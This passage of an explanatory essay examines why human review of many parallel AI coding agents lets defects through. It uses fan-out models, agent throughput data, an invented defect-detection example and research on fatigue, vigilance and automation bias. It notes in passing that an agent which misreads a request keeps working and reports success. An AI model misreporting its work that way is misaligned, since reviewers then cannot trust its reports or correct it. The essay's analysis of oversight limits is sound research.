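# Human review of many AI coding agents: why defects get through and what machine-checkable specifications offer

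## Coding agents and the person who reviews their work

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by itself, editing files, running commands and submitting the result. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are widely used examples. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) traces the change from tools that guessed the next few words as a programmer typed, to assistants that wrote a function or a file on request, to agents that take on a whole feature or bug report. In this account, the developer's remaining work is to set goals and permissions and to review the final changes.

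One developer can now run several coding agents at once but usually still has to read and approve whatever they produce. People disagree about whether anyone can do this well enough to catch the defects. Those who doubt it have proposed handing the review to other agents, reading only selected changes, or writing down what the code must do in a form precise enough for a program to check.

### From request to merge

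In an invented example, an online shop delivers free on orders of 50 euros or more, and its owner wants to add a 10 percent discount code. A developer types the request into a coding agent. The agent searches the repository (the store of the program's source code and its past versions), finds the files that compute prices, and drafts a plan. Then it edits two of those files and runs the tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might check that 60 euros of goods cost 54 euros with the discount code. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes its code and tries again. It may also write a few new tests.

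Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the codebase. In code review, someone other than the author examines the changes before they are merged into the main version of the program. The reviewer sees the old and new versions of the changed lines side by side, along with the test results, and can comment, ask for corrections, reject the changes or approve them. When the author is an agent, the reviewer may well be the developer who gave it the task, and she is then reading the code for the first time.

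Suppose the agent's code compares the 50 euros with the total before the discount. A customer with 52 euros of goods and a discount code pays 46.80 euros and still gets free delivery. The owner meant the amount the customer pays, so this is a defect, which is a fault that makes code behave differently than it should, whether or not anyone has noticed. Every test passes, because the old tests never combined a discount with the delivery rule and the agent wrote the new ones from the same reading of the request. The changed lines look fine too. To catch the defect, a reviewer has to know or ask which total the owner meant.

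### Approval without understanding

Suppose the reviewer does not ask. She watched the agent work in a terminal window an hour ago, which is monitoring. Now she has five more pull requests waiting, sees twelve changed lines and a row of green marks, and clicks "approve". Her click is an approval, a recorded yes. When the owner notices the missing delivery fees and asks who let the change through, the record shows her name and she has to answer for the result, which is accountability. Monitoring, approval and accountability did not give her oversight, which is a person's ability to notice that an agent's work is wrong and to stop or correct it in time. She could have stopped the change, but nothing she looked at gave her a reason to.

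Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power (she can act to avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and about what to do), self-control (she can decide on a course of action and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to avert the harm). They treat staying attentive as part of self-control, so a task too dull for a normal person to focus on can undermine oversight even when the person is willing and well informed. A mere observer, who can see harm coming but cannot interfere, lacks causal power. The shop's reviewer can interfere, and would want to, but lacks epistemic access.

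If she reviews one change a day, it seems fair to object that she had the ability and did not use it, since the owner was a phone call away. The objection seems much less fair if she reviews thirty. Whether she had the ability matters for blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight is equivalent to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning reviewer who cannot oversee the work is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if her employer holds her accountable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn about this arrangement, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm and everyone else gets an illusion of human control.

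Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the number of defects that reviewers stopped would be evidence of oversight, unlike the number of pull requests they approved.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from oversight by the person's causal role. A person is a gate if the process cannot continue without her contribution, and a switch if the process would run without her but she can step in from outside and redirect it. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, is a gate, and clicking does not make her an overseer. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the switch role, though they allow that one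 person can hold both roles. A required code review is a gate in their scheme. The broader definition of oversight above also covers a reviewer at a gate, provided she understands the change well enough to catch a fault and is free to send it back.

### Several agents at once

The simplest way to run several agents is to open several windows. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer with three Claude Code sessions: one builds a feature for the visible part of a website, one fixes a bug on the server and one writes tests. When the bug session stops to ask a question, the developer answers it while the other two carry on. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation who already worked this way. Most ran two to four sessions at once, and three was the most common number. Each developer's maximum ranged from three to eight, although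 one also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers tended to start a second session because they were waiting for the first.

These developers divide the work in advance and try to keep the sessions separate so that agents do not make conflicting edits. They track progress with rows of terminal windows, written logs and dashboards they built themselves. They still missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was working on which feature.

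Agents can also delegate work to other agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) describes how the main agent in Codex can start subagents and send each one a message with its task. Each subagent works on the same files as the main agent but in its own conversation, and reports back when it finishes. In one of the paper's set-ups, the main agent had instructions to use up to 20 subagents. Counting sessions per developer can therefore understate how many agents contribute to the work each developer receives.

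Some teams of agents are larger. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), researcher Nicholas Carlini reports having 16 agents write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) in a shared codebase without active human intervention. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from an industry event in November where Clement Pang presented Intent, an open-source system for directing many agents. Intent keeps a graph of which tasks block or conflict with others, and gives agents specialised roles. Pang prefers review agents that never saw the discussion behind the code, because they regularly spot an option the original agent had not considered.

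The developer does not have to be present either. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes using a small computer to start a Claude Code session on eight repositories five times a day. The agent sorts incoming issues, repairs failing builds and writes features Holloran requested the night before. It then opens pull requests and assigns them to Holloran, who reviews and merges them.

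Running several coding agents at once is much more common inside OpenAI than outside it. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex usage inside and outside the company. In the week before June 11, 2026, 28.6 percent of OpenAI's workers had five or more agents running simultaneously at some point, and only 10.7 percent never had two. Outside the company, 67.4 percent of users on organisational accounts and 63.9 percent on individual accounts never ran two at once, and most of the others peaked at two. OpenAI does not limit its workers' use, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that these workers are not typical but treat them as an indication of where others may be heading.

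These figures are peaks, and they count agents that overlap for little more than half a minute. Averages are lower. The evaluation group METR measured seven of its own technical staff in January (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). One person averaged at least 2.32 main agents during active periods, and the rest averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. So a developer who reaches five agents on a busy afternoon may well spend most of the week with one or two. At the 99th percentile, however, OpenAI's workers got through about 71 hours of agent work per day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

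The tasks are growing too. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Among individual users, the share who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. A reviewer presumably has more to read after a day-long task than after a ten-minute one, and a count of agents doesn't reflect that difference.

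AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Quantity is a better measure of the burden on reviewers, and the company names human code review as a new bottleneck. Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, with all of it subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. The two companies may count differently, so the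 gap between 75 and 80 percent means little.

Coding agents have spread well beyond AI labs. Anthropic found that the share of projects with some coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* and traced a bottleneck in code review to the adoption of agents.

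### The two arguments

The argument against relying on human review runs as follows:

1. Agents produce more than a person can read.
2. People detect less under load and over long watches.
3. Even careful readers miss many defects.
4. Organisations approve unread work rather than stop.

Conclusion: more defects get through.

Before coding agents, people wrote code and their colleagues reviewed it. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this worked because senior engineers read code faster than junior engineers wrote it, although nobody had planned it that way. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it, so reviewers can no longer keep up.

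Too much code leads to missed defects only if people approve changes they have not read, which is why the argument needs its last premise. If an organisation held back every change until somebody had read it properly, the result would be a long queue and idle agents. Osmani thinks people are already approving unread code, and that this became normal without anyone deciding on it, as reviewers fell behind. The premises about attention and about careful readers concern changes that someone does look at, so they could hold even in an organisation that never merges an unread line. The limits of careful readers would apply even to a developer with one agent and plenty of time to review its work.

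The argument for specifications starts from the idea of a machine-checkable specification, a statement of what code must do that is precise enough for a program to decide or test whether the code satisfies it. For the shop, it might state that for every basket and every discount code, delivery is free exactly when the customer pays 50 euros or more for the goods. A test tries one basket, while this sentence covers all of them. The argument has three premises:

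1. A specification is shorter and steadier than the code.
2. The checker can be trusted.
3. The specification says what was wanted.

Conclusion: people can read the specification instead of the code.

The conclusion needs every premise. "Steadier" means that the specification stays the same while agents rewrite the code, so a person can read it once and rely on it through many pull requests. If it were as long as the code, or changed as often, reading it would save no time. If the checker accepted code that breaks the specification, a person who had read only the specification would know nothing about the code. The third premise depends more on people than on programs. Suppose the developer who formalizes the shop's rule takes "orders of 50 euros or more" to mean the total before the discount. The checker will then correctly report that the agent's code meets its specification, but the customer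 with 52 euros of goods will still get free delivery.

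## How much agent output one person can review

The argument against human review starts with the claim that agents produce more than a person can read. People often support this by comparing how fast agents write code with how fast people read it. In their survey of earlier work, Long and colleagues put agents at 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute and focused human readers at 20 to 40. If these figures were right, one agent would write about five times as fast as a person reads, and nobody could keep up with several.

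### Writing speed and reading speed

Both ranges come from one developer's blog post, Crosley's *Your Agent Writes Faster Than You Can Read*, which calls the numbers illustrative. The post calculates the range of 140 to 200 lines a minute from the code Crosley's own agent changed in 30 sessions in January and February 2026, leaving out blank space and boilerplate. The human range of 20 to 40 lines a minute is an estimate of how fast Crosley wrote code before using agents, so it isn't evidence about reading. Long and colleagues mistook it for a reading speed. It looks high even for writing, since it means a new line every 1.5 to 3 seconds.

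Crosley's rule of thumb is that anyone who spends less than a minute on 100 changed lines is scrolling. Even at 100 lines a minute, reading what the agent writes in one minute takes 1.4 to 2 minutes. In the case that opens the post, the agent reworked 47 files in nine minutes and every test passed. Crosley merged the change, and learned only from a teammate's question three days later that the payment service now retried failed requests on a different schedule. Three Dots' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a post on a software-engineering blog, describes a much larger change, a feature that seemed simple but came to 50,000 lines. Reading it at 100 lines a minute would take more than eight hours.

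A second comparison uses tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. Each is about three-quarters of an English word. Adults read non-fiction at about 5.3 tokens per second, according to Long and colleagues' conversion. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, and found median writing speeds of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex.

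These measurements are better, but they cover only the time when the model is producing text. The agents spent more than half of their working time running commands and tests. Over the whole 2,783 hours, they produced 186.9 million tokens, or about 19 per second, which is three and a half times reading speed. Some of this output, including two-fifths of Codex's, was internal reasoning that no reviewer reads.

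An agent that writes faster than a person reads can still leave the reader time to catch up if it works for only part of the day. In Zhu and colleagues' data, agents wrote about 4.3 million tokens per developer over roughly eight months. Reading all of it at the speed of ordinary prose would take about 230 hours, or between one and two hours per working day. People inspecting code for defects read more slowly than that, and the heaviest users presumably had far more to read than the average. Even so, the premise that agents write more than one person can review looks doubtful for a developer who runs one or two agents now and then. It looks much more plausible for OpenAI's heaviest Codex users, whose agents work a combined 71 hours per day. If those agents write 19 tokens per second, each day's output would take some 250 hours to read.

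### Fan-out

Robotics researchers faced a similar question in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to control several robots. They used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can supervise before some wait idle or go unwatched. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it going again. In their simplest example, a robot drives in the direction the user chose until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits.

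Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot runs alone for 12 minutes and takes 3 minutes to redirect, a person can redirect four others while it runs, and so can manage five in total. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the time a robot runs alone as free time that the person can spend on other robots or other work.

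More autonomy does not always free more time, though. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long while, but writing the instructions could take the user more time than the extra independence saves. They also expect interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the user has to choose which robot to help and then work out what it was doing. They think regaining that context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea on simulated robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), extra robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight in a search task, and the researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

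The formula also assumes that the person responds at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the time a vehicle spends waiting. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so vehicles queue when several need help. A vehicle also waits when the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

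With 3 minutes of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation where each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and the main source of waiting was problems the operator had not noticed. Capacity fell by 36 percent even in a highly automated version, which should have reduced the waiting. They offer the new formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can manage, not as an exact prediction.

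In Zhu and colleagues' records, coding agents worked on a request for a median of 38 seconds and an average of 4.3 minutes. The median pause before the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes. If the pause approximates interaction time, the original formula gives a fan-out of about 1.5 for the median request and 4 for the average one. The approximation is crude because the developer may have been reading, typing or away from the desk. Even so, the result is close to the two to four sessions that most of Long and colleagues' interviewees ran.

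The same arithmetic fails for long tasks. One request in a hundred kept the agent busy for 44 minutes or more. For a 44-minute run, the formula gives 32 agents per person, but 1.4 minutes is rarely enough to review that much work.

### Where coding agents break the formula's assumptions

When a coding agent finishes its task, somebody still has to read its pull request, whereas a robot that has reached its target needs no more attention. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents and asked them to draw how they supervised the work. They compared the drawings with Thomas Sheridan's classic model of supervision, developed for machines such as autopilots. In that model, checking the result is part of monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage that began when the agent stopped. One developer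 explained that a plan never captures everything they want, that the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and that the guesses only become visible at review.

Developers who found a fault either corrected it or sent the agent back with new instructions, and then reviewed the result again, so a person may have to read one change several times. Park and colleagues also analysed developers' discussions on Reddit. In the first 30 threads, 366 of 1,114 excerpts about supervision concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

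Review puts a limit on what longer runs can achieve. Suppose that an agent works alone for *n* minutes, that each of those minutes leaves *r* minutes of reading, and that the developer needs *s* minutes to write the next request. Interaction time is then *s* + *r* × *n*, and

Fan-out = *n* ÷ (*s* + *r* × *n*) + 1

As the runs get longer, *s* matters less, and the fan-out approaches 1 ÷ *r* + 1. If each minute of agent work takes half a minute to read and each request takes two minutes to write, agents that run for ten minutes allow a fan-out of 2.4, and agents that run for an hour allow 2.9. The fan-out can't exceed 3, however long the agents run. The kind of work makes a large difference. An agent that hunts for a bug for six hours and then changes three lines leaves very little to read, so one person could supervise many such agents.

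Fan-out researchers also tend to assume that robots are independent and of the same kind, as Cummings and Mitchell do, but coding agents often share a codebase. Of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' later trial, 14 had run into overlapping or conflicting edits. One of the earlier interviewees had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

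Because changes can depend on each other, reading each one separately is not enough. In the online shop, one agent might alter how the program computes a basket's total while another writes a delivery rule that uses the total. Each change could be correct until the other is added. Thirty changes form 435 pairs, and although the changes in most pairs are unrelated, someone has to know which changes affect each other.

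The changes also differ in size. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents and found that Claude Code's were about eight times the median size of the other groups' and waited longer for a first review. Counting pull requests per day can therefore miss most of the difference between reviewers' workloads.

Finally, a robot stops when a tree blocks its way, so the user can see that its neglect time is over, but an agent that has misread the request keeps working and reports success, so the user can't see that it needs attention.

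### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer has 240 minutes a day for reading agents' changes. Each agent submits three changes a day, and each change contains 0.5 defects on average. If she reads a change for *t* minutes, her chance of finding any given defect in it is

0.7 × (1 − e^(−*t*/20))

where e is about 2.718. Her chance is 28 percent after 10 minutes and 44 percent after 20, and it never reaches 70 percent, because some defects would escape her however long she read. The time budget is generous. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with agents, cites a figure of 10 to 15 percent of working hours for developers at large organisations. In an eight-hour day, that is 48 to 72 minutes.

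Suppose that she reads every change on the day it arrives and gives each the same share of her time.

| Agents | Changes per day | Minutes per change | Defects caught per day | Defects missed per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 8 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 4 | 3.8 | 26.2 |

Going from two agents to twenty multiplies the defects by ten and roughly doubles the number she catches. She could add agents forever without catching more than 4.2 a day. With *N* agents she has 3*N* changes to read and 80/*N* minutes for each, so the number of defects she catches is

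3*N* × 0.5 × 0.7 × (1 − e^(−4/*N*)) = 1.05*N* × (1 − e^(−4/*N*))

For any positive *x*, 1 − e^(−*x*) is less than *x*, so she catches fewer than 1.05*N* × 4/*N* = 4.2 defects, whatever *N* is. Her reading rate gives the same limit. Her chance of finding a given defect rises fastest when she starts reading, by 3.5 percentage points per minute. With half a defect per change, she finds at most 0.0175 defects per minute, or 4.2 in 240 minutes. With an ordinary developer's 48 to 72 minutes, the limit would be about 0.8 to 1.3 defects.

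As long as the changes look alike to her, the reviewer could not catch more defects by dividing the 240 minutes differently, because the first minutes spent on a change find the most defects.

The first minutes of a review may be the least productive, given what Olsen and Goodrich suspect about regaining context. Three Dots similarly says that people reviewing an agent's code have to rebuild the context they would already have if they had written it by hand. Suppose the reviewer spends the first three minutes on each change working out what it is for, and finds no defects in that time. If she divides her time equally, she catches 1.8 defects a day from two agents, 2.3 from ten and only 1.0 from twenty. With 27 agents she catches none, because she never gets past the first three minutes on any change.

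The number of defects she misses depends heavily on how often the agents make mistakes. With the original detection curve, the defect rate would have to fall from one in every two changes to about one in every 44 for her to miss the same 1.2 defects with twenty agents as she does with two. Agents don't obviously make more mistakes than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that, in popular repositories, agents' pull requests contained suspicious security patterns no more often than people's did and needed no more follow-up work per line. But if agents introduce defects at the same rate as people, a reviewer with ten times as many changes still has ten times as many defects to find.

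### What happens if the reviewer refuses to hurry

Now suppose she spends 30 minutes on every change, whatever the pressure. She can read eight a day. Two agents submit six, so she keeps up. Three submit nine, and the queue grows by one a day. With ten agents it grows by 22 a day, and with twenty by 52. After 20 working days with ten agents, 440 changes are waiting, which is 55 working days of reading. By the time she reaches the last of them, the code around it will have changed, and an agent may have to redo the work.

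The number of defects she misses no longer depends on the number of agents, as long as she always has eight changes a day to read. At 30 minutes per change she finds about 54 percent of the defects, so she catches 2.2 a day and misses 1.8. But the third agent adds only two changes a day to what she can read, and the fourth only lengthens the queue. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects to line-by-line human review because it limits the agents' output to what the reviewer can handle.

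Even when the queue is not growing, the reviewer has little slack. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The example, however, assumes that she reads as well in her fourth hour as in her first.

### Whether better tools raise the limit

The reviewer's tools stay the same in the example, and better ones might let her review more. Some evidence from robotics supports this. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* mentions experiments in which interface design had a large effect on how many robots people could control at once.

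For coding agents, Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot. It shows which tasks depend on one another or touch the same files, keeps a log of each session, and displays a dashboard of agents that have finished, stalled or asked a question. They tested it with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer spent 20 minutes on each of two small apps, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for the other. The order varied between participants. Each app came with six short written tasks.

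| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
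| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Participants finished tickets 63 percent faster and supervised about one more agent at peak. They finished only 36 percent more tickets, partly because anyone who completed all six had none left. The differences in control and in success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest improvement in either.

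Nine participants saw no difference between the set-ups in how easy the agents' output was to verify, while four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three with the ordinary set-up. The interviews suggest that ParallelPilot helped so little with verification because some participants engaged less with the agents' work when using it. One felt a tendency to keep moving forward, asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting less deeply. Another, who preferred to work without ParallelPilot, reported "not thinking as hard" with it. Two said that switching between sessions by hand, a chore the tool removed, had helped them remember what each agent was doing because they had to reconstruct it.

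Long and colleagues did not ask participants to review or merge code, and did not measure how accurately they could judge it. The trial shows that a tool can make agents easier to track, so that one person gets more work out of them, but it provides no evidence that the person can judge more of that work. In the invented example, if the ten agents produced 63 percent more changes, the defects the reviewer catches each day would rise from 3.5 to 3.7, and those she misses from 11.5 to 20.7.

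A tool that helped her judge the code would do more good. If she found defects twice as fast, changing the 20 in the formula to 10, the ceiling would double to 8.4 a day. With twenty agents, she would then catch 6.9 of the 30 defects and miss 23.1, down from 26.2.

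## Overload, fatigue, lapses of attention and misplaced trust

A real reviewer probably reads less well at the end of the day than at the start, unlike the reviewer in the invented example. The argument's second premise is that people detect less when their workload is heavy and when they have been monitoring for a long time.

Suppose that she approves a faulty change at 4 p.m. It is the thirtieth she has read that day, and the other 29 were sound. Psychologists have described at least five things that might have gone wrong:

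- Cognitive overload: the change demanded more attention or working memory than she had, so she lost track of part of it.
- Fatigue: hours of mental work had worn her down, and only rest would have restored her.
- Vigilance decrement: she had been watching for rare signals for a long time, and people detect fewer of them as a watch goes on.
- Prevalence effect: defects had been rare all day, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
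- Automation bias: she accepted the machine's output, such as a row of passing tests, in place of her own checking. A close relative is complacency, in which a person stops looking because the machine has been reliable so far.

The remedies differ. A break won't help someone who trusts the green marks, and hiding the green marks won't help someone who is exhausted.

### Overload and fatigue

A single sprawling change can overload a well-rested reviewer, but the overload ends when she stops reviewing it. Fatigue builds up over hours and persists when she moves on to easier work.

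White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured mental load with a device often used to study distracted drivers. A small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzes every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button each time. People press later when the main task demands more. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long, and used the chatbot Gemini for half of them. They reacted 11.2 percent more slowly with Gemini, and were still 6.9 percent slower in the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use it. Yet they rated their workload the same with and without Gemini.

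So the students carried extra load without noticing it. Their quiz scores were close to the maximum with and without Gemini, so their understanding did not suffer and they weren't overloaded in the strict sense. Harder code might have overloaded them, or it might have shown that Gemini's explanations were worth the effort.

Checking AI output may also tire people. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people work on three Python tasks with various forms of AI assistance or none. The assistants reduced workload, sped up the work and improved accuracy. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and part of the rise was explained by the burden of checking the AI's code, which the researchers estimated from traces such as failures, pauses and repeated edits. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026),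 engineers who felt accountable for AI output described the extra effort of verifying and justifying it. One checked every result line by line, so the most conscientious reviewers may be the first to tire.

The most widely reported figures on this kind of fatigue come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group and University of California, Riverside survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of the respondents who used AI said they had experienced it. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives figures of 18 percent in software engineering, 26 percent in marketing and about 9 percent among managers.

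Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload than those who did less, according to Particle.news' *‘AI Brain Fry’ Emerges as Oversight of Multiple AI Tools*. The article also reports that perceived productivity rose with the number of AI tools up to three, then fell. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business* reports that people with brain fry made 11 percent more minor errors and 39 percent more major ones.

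These results are self-reported, and the survey can't establish cause. People in exhausting jobs may be more likely to use several AI tools, and people who feel foggy may remember more mistakes. It may also be a coincidence that the peak at three tools matches the three sessions developers most often run in parallel, since a tool in this survey could be a chatbot or an image generator.

None of this research measured whether tired or overloaded reviewers let more defects through, but two older findings are related. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites work that linked longer review queues to more defect-prone changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that Chromium OS developers who had done more reviews were less likely to identify a security defect, and it recommends balancing review loads to avoid fatigue.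 However, the number of past reviews is a poor measure of how tired someone was during a particular review, and busy reviewers may miss more defects because they get the hardest code.

The obvious remedy for overload is to ask less of the reviewer at once, by giving them smaller changes or something more concrete than code to judge. In a user study for *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people reported lower mental load when an assistant let them judge AI-written code through tests. To limit fatigue, the programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, according to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, though his advice comes from experience rather than an experiment.

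### Long watches

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Now and then the pointer jumped twice as far, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

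*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes from Mackworth's work and many similar later studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm should therefore detect unlikely faults, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

The vigilance decrement appears when signals are rare and brief and the watcher has little else to do. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) notes that many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding, and leaves open whether the results apply to a busy office.

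Watching a coding agent's terminal is much like watching Mackworth's clock, because text scrolls past and almost none of it matters. Reading a pull request is less like it, because the faulty line stays on the screen and the reviewer can go back to it. Attention may still fade within a single review. In an experiment described in *First Come First Served* (2022), 34 of 56 participants found one bug when it came first in the change, but only 18 of 50 found it when it came last. Position made no significant difference for another bug. The participants may have lost concentration, but they may also have run out of patience or felt they had done enough once they had found something.

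### Rare defects

In the founding experiment on the prevalence effect, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial X-ray images of baggage and varied how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

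When targets are rare, people might miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from clutter, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the effect comes almost entirely from the demand for stronger evidence. The threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while the ability to tell targets from clutter showed no significant change. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

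A higher threshold is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that each change leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. For sound changes, the impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for faulty changes the same curve with an average of 2. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should object whenever her impression exceeds

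1 + ½ × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

where *p* is the share of changes that are faulty. If half are faulty, the threshold is 1 and she misses 16 percent of the faults. If one in a hundred is faulty, the threshold is 3.3 and she misses 90 percent. Yet her verdicts are now right 99 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent before.

The trouble is that a missed fault usually costs more than a needless objection. If it costs *w* times as much, the best threshold becomes

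1 + ½ × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *w*))

With *w* = 99 and one fault per hundred changes, the threshold returns to 1 and she again misses 16 percent of the faulty changes. But she also objects to about 19 sound changes for every faulty one she stops. An employer who wants a reviewer to keep catching rare faults has to accept many false alarms.

Surprisingly, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, presumably because they could tell from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare targets are. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the shift with feedback but not without it. Code reviewers seldom learn straight away whether an approval was right, so laboratory figures may overstate how far their thresholds move.

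But rare targets can also cause misses when searchers get no feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search 1,420 displays for the letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10 or 50 percent of them, and nobody received feedback. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses of data from 60 people, mind wandering accounted for the bulk of the prevalence effect. If that holds up, the prevalence effect is partly a lapse of attention and is less distinct from the vigilance decrement than the definitions suggest.

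Most remedies have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback raised detection. These bursts also raised false alarms. In code review, the equivalent would be to slip known defects into the queue and promptly tell the reviewer which ones she had missed. In simulated breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having a second person read the images.

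### Fewer defects, a larger share missed

If the prevalence effect holds for code, a reviewer will miss a larger share of defects as agents produce fewer of them. Wolfe's miss rates give a rough idea of the size of the effect, although they are unlikely to carry over exactly. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 changes are faulty and the reviewer misses 7 percent of those, letting 35 through. If the agents improve until only 10 out of 1,000 are faulty and she misses 30 percent of those, she lets 3 through.

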